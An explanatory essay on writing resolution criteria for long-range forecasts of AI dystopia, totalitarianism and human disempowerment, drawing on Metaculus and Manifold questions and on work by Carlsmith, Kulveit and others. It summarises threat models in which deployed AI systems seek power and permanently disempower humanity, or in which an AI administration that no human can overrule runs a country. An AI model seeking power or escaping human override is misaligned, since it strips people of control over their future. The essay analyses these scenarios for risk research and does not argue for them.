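# Resolution criteria for long-range forecasts of AI dystopia, totalitarianism and disempowerment

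## What a forecast needs before it can be settled

Forecasting websites collect probabilities for future events, most of them near-term, such as who will win an election or whether a company will release a product by June. Some questions are about whether artificial intelligence will bring a dystopia, a totalitarian order or the disempowerment of humanity (people losing the ability to steer their own future) by 2050, 2100 or later. Every forecasting question has resolution criteria, the written rules that define what counts as the event and which sources will be used to judge whether it happened. When the date arrives, a person or body applies those rules and declares the outcome, which is called resolving or settling the question. Only then can a site score the forecasts or pay out the bets. None of the long-range questions about AI dystopia or disempowerment has come due yet.

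The question *Which AI future will we get?* runs until 2150 on Manifold, a site where users bet play money. Traders choose among five futures that the question's creator took from *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. One option, "AI-Dystopia", is described as a future in which AI "produces great harm but our civilization recognizably continues". Traders put its probability at 9%.

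The option names no statistic or publication to settle it by, and no threshold for "great harm". In 2150 the resolver (the person or body that declares the outcome) would have to judge how much harm there had been, whether AI had caused it, and whether civilisation was still recognisable, presumably to someone from the 2020s. One trader asked whether a concentration of power among the wealthy would count. Another asked where "great harm" sits between "super-tiktok" and a close call with extinction, and someone replied with a list written by ChatGPT that ran from mass unemployment to engineered pathogens. A third doubted that anyone could separate the effects of AI from those of automation in general. Someone also joked that in an AI dystopia the market would have to resolve as "Singularia", the option in which AIs act as benevolent gods. The concern is fair, because the resolver would live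 in the world they were judging and might not be free to describe it.

The market's creator concedes that it is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market", and plans to resolve it using its own probabilities as a guide unless they look mistaken or manipulated. This is partly circular, because a trader who expects the price to guide the resolution has a reason to bet on what other traders will think.

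### The parts of a question

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people enter probabilities directly instead of betting money. Its *Question Template* has fields for question authors to fill in: a title, a paragraph of context, the resolution criteria, a primary and a secondary source, optional fine print, a log of changes and a closing date.

The resolution criteria determine how a question is settled. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract and lets the context paragraph influence a verdict only in rare cases. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also suffers, long before the question is settled, because it blends answers to two different questions. Some of the traders behind the 9% for AI-Dystopia may have had inequality in mind and others a near-extinction, and the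 price doesn't distinguish between them.

A question's title can mislead even when its resolution criteria are sound. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires reviewers to check that the title is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria. For example, a question titled "Will AI bring a dystopia?" could have criteria that concern a single unemployment figure. It would resolve cleanly, but most people who saw the forecast under that title would misread it.

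A question has a closing date, when forecasting stops, and a resolution date, when the author expects the answer to be known. The resolution date is often only a guess. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), its version of the five-futures question, closes on December 30, 2049 and is due to resolve two days later. Its forecasters have put 26.3% on AI-Dystopia. Manifold's figure is 9%, but the two deadlines are a century apart, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two crowds disagree. A dystopia that began in the 2030s and ended by 2100 could count as AI-Dystopia in the Metaculus question but not in Manifold's.

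The source is the publication or dataset used to settle the forecast. A question's author may want to know what the source itself will declare (when will the World Health Organization declare a pandemic over?) or may use it as a stand-in for the truth. Metaculus assumes the author wants the truth unless the question is worded otherwise. If a source disappears, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent, which is likely to matter for a question due in 2100.

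Sites also differ over who may resolve a question. On Metaculus only administrators may do so, and the site's *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out questions that would take them more than about fifteen minutes to settle, unless the subject is important enough to justify the work. On Manifold the creator of a question normally settles it. Polymarket, a market that runs on cryptocurrency, can send a disputed outcome to a vote of token holders.

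### Yes, no, a mixture, or nothing

A two-way question normally resolves yes or no, but Manifold also allows it to resolve to a percentage. The creator of the 2150 market promises to choose the closest option if none of the five applies, and to split the resolution between options in an edge case. If the resolver judged the world to be 60% AI-Dystopia and 40% something else, a dystopia share would pay 0.60 mana instead of the one mana it pays for a clear yes.

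Sometimes a resolver cannot apply the criteria and closes the question without an outcome, which is annulment in the broad sense. Since April 2023, Metaculus has divided these cases into two types. A question resolves as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has vanished. It resolves as "Annulled" when the question itself is unclear, even though the facts are known. Forecasters get no score in either case. A dystopia question seems more likely to end as "Annulled" than "Ambiguous", because people in 2150 may know how they live and still disagree about whether to call it a dystopia.

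Metaculus also warns against questions that can resolve yes but have no clear way to resolve no. Such a question will realistically either resolve yes or be annulled, which biases the forecasts. "Will AI cause a dystopia?" comes close to being one unless its criteria specify what would show that no dystopia had occurred.

Annulment can also be part of the design. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves "N/A" if humanity is extinct, so its prices apply only to futures in which people survive. Although nobody could carry out the rule after extinction, traders can still use it to determine which futures to ignore.

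### Prices and scores

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 for a yes and trades at 9 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 15% buys it, expecting to collect 15 cents on average and gain 6. Such purchases push the price up until traders no longer expect to profit by buying. One can therefore read the price as a rough probability, at least when the contract pays out soon.

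Manifold uses mana, which has no cash value, while Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange that uses real money. Polymarket now has an international exchange that runs on cryptocurrency and a federally regulated one, Polymarket US. In late October, McKay (2026) reported in *Polymarket Temporarily Froze Trading After Hackers Reportedly Stole Millions Via Third-Party Service* that the theft had hit the international exchange. Most of the money on these sites has little to do with the far future. In January 2026, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

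Metaculus has no contracts and no price. Forecasters type in a probability, the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent entries, and once the question resolves each forecaster gets a score. The score has to come from a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, so that lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and reports some number *r*. The penalty to expect is

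0.3 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.7 × *r*²

which comes to 0.21 for an honest report of 0.3, and to 0.25 for a report of either 0.1 or 0.5. Shading the truth by any amount *d*, up or down, adds *d*² to the expected penalty.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community, stressed that Brier scoring exists to reward this kind of honesty. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that some other proper rules amount to "capital punishment" for a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong. The choice of rule matters most near 0 and 1, where many forecasts of catastrophe lie.

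On the questions that resolved in 2021, the combined forecast of Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. That is a good record, but it can only cover questions that have resolved, and skill on those is indirect evidence of skill on questions that resolve in 2100.

### The clairvoyance test

The standard check on a question's wording is whether someone who can see the whole future could answer it without first asking what you meant. Metaculus calls this "Phil Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test", but the idea is older than his tournaments. It comes from decision analysts at Stanford Research Institute, who interviewed experts to turn their judgement into probabilities and were using the test by 1972. Two of the group described its interviewing methods in a journal article, *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von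 Holstein, 1975). According to the glossary of a later handbook, *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978), a clairvoyant must be able to state the value as a single number "without asking questions for clarification".

The group's own example was the price of wheat. A clairvoyant couldn't give "the price of wheat in 1974", because there are many kinds of wheat, sold in different quantities on different days and exchanges, each with a buying and a selling price. The clairvoyant could give the closing price of durum wheat on a named exchange on June 30, 1975. The clairvoyant knows the same things in both cases, so the problem with the first question must be its wording.

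A clairvoyant who could see every payroll, prison and ballot box of 2150 still couldn't settle the AI-Dystopia option without knowing who must be harmed, compared with what, whether longer lives offset the harm, and how much of it AI must cause. A sister market, Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, gives more detail. Its description of AI-Dystopia covers greater surveillance by governments and companies, massive job losses alongside the enrichment of a tiny elite, entrenched inequality, and the loss of people's ability to refuse or subvert orders. But the description gives no amounts and leaves open whether all of these conditions must hold.

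That second market also resolves on the opinions of Manifold's moderators in 2150. It technically passes the test, since a clairvoyant could report what the moderators will say. But the forecast is then about the moderators' opinions, and someone who wants to know about dystopia has to decide how far to trust them.

Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that have difficulty passing the test. Nobody has said how to define such a goal or distinguish it from one the creators supplied. Metaculus recommends breaking a vague theme into several checkable questions. For the decline of the United States as a world power, it suggests asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will cease to be the leading reserve currency, and whether publicly held debt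 will pass 200% of GDP.

### Rigour against relevance

Repairs of this kind have a drawback, as the advice on national collapse shows. Metaculus considers "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question. A clearer one is what score the country will receive in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. The advocacy organisation Freedom House publishes the report every year, rating political rights and civil liberties in each country. A clairvoyant could settle the question by reading the score in the report.

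The Freedom House score is still a judgement by analysts, although they apply a published method year after year. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, observes that democracy indices rely too heavily on expert opinion to convince a sceptic. A fall in the score is also not the same as a collapse. The country could go bankrupt or split in two while its rating held up for a while, and the rating could fall without anything most people would call a collapse. A totalitarian regime, which such criteria are meant to detect, might well shut down the organisation that does the rating. The clairvoyant would then report that no score exists, and the question would need a fallback.

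Forecasters can often make a short-range question precise without losing much of its meaning. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions about 2026, replaces "Will Congress do a good job?" with whether Congress's approval rating will exceed 40% on December 1, and then with whether a particular newspaper's tracker will show it above 40% in its first update after that date. Approval is a limited measure of a good job, but readers know what is being measured and have the answer within a year.

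*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting existential risks, those that threaten the survival or future of humanity. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously, and by then it could be too late to act on the answers. Questions about near-term events resolve quickly, but their relevance to the long-run danger is open to dispute. The paper recommends a portfolio of questions, some "rigorously resolvable albeit of shaky relevance" and others plainly relevant but hard to resolve.

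Their worked example is a chain of three questions: whether AI systems will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, whether annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045, and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Anyone can settle the programming question from a results table. The catastrophe question is the one people want answered, but settling it requires judging what happened and whether AI caused it. For contrast, a second chain starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, which could be settled with certainty but would carry no information about AI.

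The programming question serves as an indicator, meaning that it asks about a nearer event that should change the forecast of a distant one. To choose indicators, Karger and colleagues propose asking superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments, how likely the distant outcome is if the indicator happens and how likely it is if the indicator does not. A good indicator produces a wide gap between the two average answers and little disagreement among the forecasters on each. This measures how relevant skilled forecasters believe an indicator to be, which is all that anyone can measure before the distant date arrives. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how fast the link between near indicators and far outcomes weakens.

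## What "dystopia", "totalitarianism" and "disempowerment" could mean

A long-range question about AI dystopia can be resolved only if someone has defined what would count as a dystopia. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have proposed conflicting definitions of "dystopia", "totalitarianism" and "disempowerment". Some of these conflicts would remain even if everyone knew every fact about the year 2100.

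### Dystopia

Aaronson and Barak modelled their five AI worlds on a 1995 paper in which Russell Impagliazzo named five worlds for complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, so we live in exactly one of them without knowing which. Aaronson and Barak instead concentrated on extreme cases, and they warn that the future could mix several of their worlds or be something they didn't describe.

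In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI, like nuclear power, is useful but falls well short of what people once hoped. In Futurama, AI changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. People still use it as a tool, and it reduces poverty and widens access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, the change is just as large but for the worse. The other two worlds assume far more powerful systems that improve themselves without human help. In Singularia they look after people like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they cause human extinction through hostility or indifference.

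Futurama and AI-Dystopia have similar technical assumptions, so a resolver who knew exactly how capable AI had become still couldn't tell which of the two had arrived. The descriptions differ on measurable things, such as jobs, cameras and the share of income going to the rich. But AI could lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty and also put them under constant surveillance, and then both descriptions would fit. Aaronson and Barak concede that people could disagree about whether the same future was Futurama or AI-Dystopia. They compare this to disagreement about the present, which some people already see as a dystopia because of the remaining inequality, while others point to the billions who have escaped poverty.

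More data wouldn't settle such an argument, because two people could accept the same statistics for 2150 and still choose different worlds if one cares more about poverty and the other about freedom. One reader of the essay asked for another world, in which civilisation changes quickly into a mixture of good and bad that people judge differently. This fairly describes the overlap between Futurama and AI-Dystopia.

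Aaronson and Barak also say that humanity could move from one world to another, and that one purpose of regulation is to prevent a slide from Futurama into AI-Dystopia. Anyone writing a question about these worlds therefore has to specify whether it concerns conditions on a particular day, over most of the period, or at any time before the deadline.

### Totalitarianism

In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features of totalitarianism: an official ideology, a single mass party usually led by one person, police terror, a near-monopoly on mass communication, a near-monopoly on weapons, and central direction of the economy. An article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses a looser definition, which distinguishes totalitarian regimes from other autocracies by the complete, enforced subservience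 of the whole population to the state. It adds that such states typically rely on mass violence, surveillance, intrusive policing and an imposed ideology.

An AI-era regime could meet one of the two definitions but not the other. A government might control everyone through automated surveillance while leaving the economy to private companies and having no mass party. It would be totalitarian by 80,000 Hours' definition but would have at most four of the six classic features.

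People who worry about AI and totalitarianism are often thinking of a regime that never falls, which 80,000 Hours calls stable totalitarianism. Such a regime would have to emerge, dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. Past regimes have fallen because foreign enemies defeated them, people at home resisted, or the dictator died and his successors changed course. AI could weaken all three threats by giving a state a military advantage, detecting dissent early, and continuing to pursue a dictator's goals after his death. The 80,000 Hours article describes stable totalitarianism in one place as lasting "many millennia, or even in perpetuity" and in another as lasting centuries or millennia, so a regime that collapsed after 300 years would meet only the second description.

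In a 2008 essay on the totalitarian threat, the economist Bryan Caplan put a 5% chance on a world totalitarian government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours cites his figure and gives its own rough estimate for stable totalitarianism, below 1% over about the next century. The estimates are compatible because they concern different events. Caplan requires a world government, while 80,000 Hours would also count a regime that entrenched itself in a single great power. Caplan also allows ten times as long for the regime to appear. Confirming his forecast would take at least a thousand years, because the government would have to last that long.

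Democracy indices can measure some of these features. A low Freedom House rating would reflect a lack of elections and a censored press. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, calls its lowest class of countries closed autocracies. Their citizens can't vote for party leaders or legislators, and 80,000 Hours reports that about 20% of countries are in this class. Scholars usually call far fewer countries totalitarian, so the class doesn't distinguish total control from ordinary dictatorship. These indices also rate countries as they are now, so they provide little evidence about whether a regime could still fall.

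Measuring domination would mean counting people as well as countries. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* reports that 3.9 billion of the world's 7.5 billion people lived in democracies in 2016, but only 2.3 billion of 8.2 billion did in 2024, a fall from 52% to 28%. A question author could set a threshold on this share, but it would be volatile, since reclassifying a single country of a billion people can move it by more than ten percentage points.

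### Disempowerment

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave one of the most careful accounts of disempowerment. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the ones before it are true:

1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
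3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation (95%).

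Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

This structure keeps most of the value judgement in the last premise. The probabilities of the first five multiply to 5.4%, the probability of disempowerment by this route, whether or not it is bad. Someone who accepted those five numbers but thought AI systems had an even chance of creating a good future without us would replace the 95% with 50% and get 2.7%. "Dystopia" is harder to separate into facts and values, because the word already means that the outcome is bad.

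Carlsmith counts disempowerment only if it is permanent, it reaches nearly everyone, and people did not intend it. His estimate also leaves out AI that gives too much power to the wrong humans. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI could strip almost everyone else of influence without making premise 5 true.

He says his premises aren't as precise as prediction markets require, though he thinks permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the individual steps. He encourages others to operationalise the premises by replacing the vague parts with conditions that someone can check, but warns that overly precise versions could exclude some of the scenarios that matter.

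*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could become disempowered even if no AI system seeks power. It counts people as disempowered when they cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour. If AI does the work instead, governments can raise revenue from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters. The paper compares this to rentier states, which are funded by oil money rather than taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

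"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may be richer than anyone today, living on investments or a basic income, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. The paper's cultural analogy is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the states they live in, although their art and traditions are in some ways flourishing. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The paper calls the political version a novel kind of totalitarian system, so a single future could meet the definitions of disempowerment, totalitarianism and dystopia.

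Suppose that by 2100 companies and ministries have handed nearly all their decisions to AI because those that refused were outcompeted, and that every system does exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues would call people disempowered, but Carlsmith's fifth premise would be false because no system sought power.

### Attempts to measure it

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They could rarely see what users did afterwards, so they mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower the user. The most common severe risk was that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs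 about reality, which they found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study measures effects on individuals in single conversations, and Sharma and colleagues describe the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent and more structural. A low rate of such conversations in 2100 therefore wouldn't show that people still governed themselves.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) works at the level of institutions. It says that no widely accepted metrics exist and proposes three based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. The metrics are how such coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, on a board of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions.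 If AI systems hold two of the seats, each of the ten still includes at least one person. If they hold three, they can decide everything without the two remaining people. The smallest coalitions have three members in both cases, so only their membership shows the change.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator would produce this state as readily as an AI system would. It shows only how concentrated power is, so a question about AI would also need the membership figures.

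*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) represents human agency at time *t* as a number *H*(*t*) between 0 (none) and 1 (strong influence). It separates this from *Q*, the probability that humanity avoids permanently losing its agency. If *H* is low and *Q* is high, people have little influence now but will probably get it back. The paper gives no calibrated scale or threshold for *H*, and its notation doesn't specify which people's influence counts. A survey of who makes decisions in 2100 could at best estimate *H*, because permanent disempowerment also depends on what can happen after 2100.

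### Handing over decisions willingly

Suppose a town lets an AI system write its budget, and every year the residents vote to keep it. After thirty years the roads are good, the taxes are low and nobody in the town can write a budget. Some people would call the residents disempowered, and others would say they chose freely and can choose differently next year.

Carlsmith wouldn't count this as disempowerment if the residents had chosen it deliberately and understood what they were doing, but they may not have realised in the first year that they would lose the skill. Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the budgets matched the residents' values. They don't consider deference or the loss of a skill disempowering in itself, just as most people lost nothing important when satellite navigation replaced steering by the stars. Sienicki and Sienicki would ask whether the town had a realistic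 way to reverse its choice. An annual vote may be of little use for reversing it if no one can take over the work.

Kulveit and colleagues would look at the pressure on the town. If businesses moved to places with AI-run budgets, a town that refused to adopt one would have grown poorer until it gave in. Residents could vote freely every time and still end up with an outcome that few of them would have chosen at the start. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues, by contrast, that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as these residents have the roads they want.

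Asking the residents wouldn't settle whether the town is disempowered. Sharma and colleagues found that, in feedback submitted by Claude's users, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher approval rate than the baseline. They think this could reflect a weakness of short-term ratings, or a real and lasting desire to defer. A forecasting question about the town would probably resolve as no disempowerment if the criterion were public satisfaction, but would clearly resolve as disempowerment if the criterion were who writes the budgets.

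### Six sources of indeterminacy

These examples involve six different problems, and a question author who fixes one of them still has to deal with the others.

Degree is the simplest part of these terms to define. Labour's share of income could fall from 60% to 40%, 20% or 5%, and none of these is obviously the threshold at which people lose their influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research problem. A question author can at least choose a number and publish it, even if it's somewhat arbitrary.

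It's harder to say which of two societies is worse when several things matter and nobody has agreed how to weigh them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises 2024 work by Bales, which separates domination (AI systems exercise power over people), incapacitation (they undermine people's power to get what they want) and disenfranchisement (they play the key role in deciding humanity's future). People could be disenfranchised but otherwise safe and rich. Suppose someone scores two societies from 0 to 10 on material hardship and on loss of political power. Society A scores 1 for hardship and 9 for loss of power, and Society B scores 6 and 5. With equal weights, B is worse, at 5.5 against 5. If loss of power gets 70% of the weight, A is worse, at 6.6 against 5.3.

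People can judge the same feature of a world differently because their values differ. In the comments on the Five Worlds essay, the physicist John Preskill asked where to find the world in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that it probably belonged in one of the existing worlds: Singularia for people who would love being cyborgs, AI-Dystopia for people who would hate it, and Futurama for everyone else. Counting the people with implants wouldn't help a resolver choose among them.

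Question writers also have to decide what AI must have caused. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan worries that fear of pandemics, climate change or AI itself could lead governments to adopt widespread surveillance, which a totalitarian movement could then take over. If this happened and AI analysed the camera footage, AI wouldn't have put the movement in power, but the movement might not have kept power without it. A resolver would have to guess how history would have gone without AI, and two competent historians could easily disagree.

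A resolver must also decide whose experience counts. A large majority might be content in a society that treats a small minority terribly. One reader of the Five Worlds essay didn't even think that the beneficiaries had to be human: if AIs led joyful and interesting lives, that was enough for Singularia. There is a similar problem with people whose wishes have changed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for someone who takes advice from an AI system:

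disempowerment = (what they could have achieved alone) − (what they can now expect to achieve)

Both terms use the goals the person had at the start. The paper leaves for future work the cases in which the advice changes those goals. A question about 2100 has to cover such cases, because most people alive then will have grown up with AI and may want things that a forecaster in the 2020s would find alarming.

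Permanence is the most awkward of the six because no one can observe it. A regime that took total control in 2060 and still ruled in 2100 would be 40 years old, younger than the Kim dynasty's rule in North Korea is today. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about civilisational collapse, where a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Such tests would give a resolver some evidence, but resolving "permanent disempowerment by 2100" as yes in 2100 would still mean forecasting what happens afterwards.

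### Whether obvious cases are enough

One reply is that vague terms do little harm, because the extreme cases are obvious. No one would need a definition to recognise that a planet of labour camps guarded by robots is a dystopia, or that a world much like ours with better medicine is not one.

How much the vagueness of these terms matters depends on how likely the borderline futures are. Let *c* be the probability of futures that everyone would count as a yes, and *b* the probability of futures that reasonable resolvers would disagree about. A forecaster who doesn't know how the resolver will treat borderline cases can defend any answer from *c* to *c* + *b*. If *c* is 5% and *b* is 1%, the range is 5% to 6% and the vagueness hardly matters. If *b* is 20%, the range is 5% to 25%. The problem is worst for rare events. If *c* is 0.5% and *b* is only 2%, the most generous reading of the question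 is five times as likely to come true as the strictest.

For extinction, *b* is close to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left some survivors would clearly not count. Carlsmith's account also works well for a violent AI takeover that leaves people with no power at all, except on whether their loss of power is permanent.

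In disempowerment without a takeover, by contrast, *b* may well be larger than *c*. Relative disempowerment is by design the milder version of the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it comes with economic growth and apparent prosperity. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. An election observer might find nothing wrong, and a count of who sits in each decisive coalition would show no change, because the voters and members of parliament are all human. Moon and Boudreaux list AI control of the agenda as one way people lose agency, but a resolver would still have to decide how many recommendations a parliament can accept before it has stopped governing.

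## How existing questions word the outcome

People who write long-range questions deal with vague terms in several ways. Some describe the outcome in prose and leave the verdict to someone's judgement. Others use a checklist, a numerical threshold, a group of imaginary visitors or a future poll. The choice of method can change the verdict on the same facts. In an invented society in 2100, for example, people are prosperous and vote in regular, honestly counted elections. AI systems watch them everywhere, even at home, and an AI administration runs the country. Ministers can make requests of it, but no human can overrule it.

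### Prose and judgement

Metaculus' question on the five AI worlds describes each world in a paragraph. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) reproduced these descriptions a week after the question opened. The paragraphs follow Aaronson and Barak's essay almost word for word, with some important cuts.

In the essay, AI in Futurama has a large positive impact on humanity overall. The Metaculus version omits this and describes AI only as a cheap, capable tool that people have got used to. A resolver has to infer from the AI-Dystopia paragraph, where the change is "markedly for the worse", that Futurama is the good outcome. The Metaculus version also omits a passage saying that AI could fizzle for political reasons, as many people would argue nuclear power did. The market that Manifold's moderators will settle uses the same shortened text, and one trader asked whether AI-Fizzle would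 cover a world that gave up on superintelligence because of a third world war. Someone in the thread called this sort of outcome "a very technical form of AI fizzle", without clearly confirming that it would count.

The test society resembles three of the five worlds. It has AI-Dystopia's surveillance, and its people can't refuse the administration's orders. But unlike AI-Dystopia, it has no impoverished majority, and most residents might think life has improved. It is as prosperous as Futurama, but people in Futurama use AI as a tool, and an administration that nobody can overrule is hardly a tool. Singularia's AIs are like benevolent gods, and some of the test society's residents would describe their administration that way.

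The outcome would therefore depend on who resolved the question. Metaculus' administrators would have to choose one world or annul the question in 2050, so the society would need to exist by then, fifty years early. The creator of Manifold's other market could look at the prices and split the payout, perhaps half to AI-Dystopia and half to Singularia. Manifold's moderators would decide by their own opinions in 2150, and the market's text has no procedure for disagreements among them.

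A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, under the post *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, objects that the essay represents each category by one typical world and that these typical worlds are far apart. This is a fair criticism of the essay as a basis for a forecasting question. The essay's descriptions help a resolver classify futures that closely resemble one of the five worlds, which are the easy cases, but give little guidance on where one world ends and the next begins.

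Some questions include a benchmark in their wording. Manifold's *ASI when? and What Civilization in year 3000?* defines a "suffering dystopia" as a world in which the average human experience is worse than that of the average slave in history. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) This is a much stricter standard than "great harm". The test society would clearly not be bad enough to meet it and would probably count as "mundane", the option for everything that isn't doom, utopia or a suffering dystopia. Even with this benchmark, the creator calls the question imprecise and advises people not to treat it as a serious source of probabilities.

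A question can also rely on other people's declarations. Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?* resolves yes if a major event fundamentally ends American democracy and several major news organisations declare that it has. The creator later added that broken norms and even illegal acts wouldn't be enough without a change to something closer to dictatorship, oligarchy or monarchy. Relying on news organisations reduces the resolver's discretion, but only while the press is free to make such a declaration.

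### A checklist

Manifold's *Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?* copies its criteria from an earlier Metaculus question. It quotes Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition of dictatorship, which is absolute power in the hands of one person or a small group "without effective constitutional limitations". But a resolver doesn't have to apply this definition. The question resolves yes if the country meets two of six criteria at any point before January 1, 2100:

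1. suspension or abolition of the Constitution for more than 365 days;
2. suspension or abolition of Congress or the Supreme Court for more than 365 days;
3. suspension or abolition of presidential term limits for any length of time;
4. a president who has gained the ability to pass laws without the consent of Congress;
5. a rating of "Not Free" from Freedom House or "Authoritarian Regime" from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that publishes its own democracy index;
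6. a one-party state, according to Wikipedia.

If the United States turned into the test society, the question would probably resolve no. The Constitution would still be in force, Congress and the Supreme Court would still meet, and several parties would contest each election. The president would have less power than today's presidents. Freedom House might decide that elections with no effect on policy don't make a country free, but that would meet only one criterion. The checklist would identify many human strongmen, but it could miss an AI administration that took over the work of government and left every office in place.

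The question could also resolve yes in a country that most people would call a democracy. The Constitution has limited presidents' terms only since 1951. Suppose voters supported one amendment that repealed the limit and another that let the president make law in some narrow area, such as tariffs. The country would meet criteria 3 and 4, and the question would resolve yes even if the president lost the next election.

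The criteria also overlap. The term limit is part of the Constitution, so suspending the whole document for more than a year would presumably suspend the limit too, and thus meet two criteria. Abolishing only the Supreme Court would meet one.

The phrase "at any point" makes the question easier to resolve yes than one about conditions in 2100. A dictatorship that lasted from 2040 to 2045 would count, even if half a century of free elections followed. Under the fine print, if the United States breaks up, the question stays open as long as one successor country has 75% of the former population. A split into two countries of equal population would presumably close the question, even if both were dictatorships.

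A checklist also depends on its author's idea of what matters. On Astral Codex Ten, a reader objected to an index of threats to American democracy that included removing another party's candidates from the ballot, and asked whether a party letting large numbers of noncitizens vote would also count. A question's author can publish the list in advance so forecasters know what they are forecasting, but people who disagree with the list will not accept the result.

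### How many criteria must be met

The number of criteria that a question requires can affect the forecast more than the criteria themselves. Suppose there are six criteria, each has a 10% chance of coming true, and they are independent, so that one coming true doesn't affect the others. The chance that none comes true is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so if any one is enough, the question has a 47% chance of resolving yes. If it takes two or more, one must also subtract the chance of exactly one:

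1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.114

or about 11%. If all six are necessary, the chance is 0.1⁶, one in a million. These figures describe the same six events, and a reader who saw only the title "Will the country become a dictatorship?" wouldn't know which rule had produced the forecast.

Real criteria are correlated. A general who seized power would probably suspend the Constitution, close Congress and ban rival parties in the same month, and the country's democracy ratings would then collapse. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a takeover that meets all six criteria at once. Without a takeover, each criterion has an independent chance of about 5.3% of being met, which keeps its overall chance at 10%. The table compares this case with full independence and with criteria that are always met together.

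| Criteria required | Independent | 5% chance of a takeover | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 47% | 31% | 10% |
| Two or more | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Three or more | 1.6% | 5.2% | 10% |
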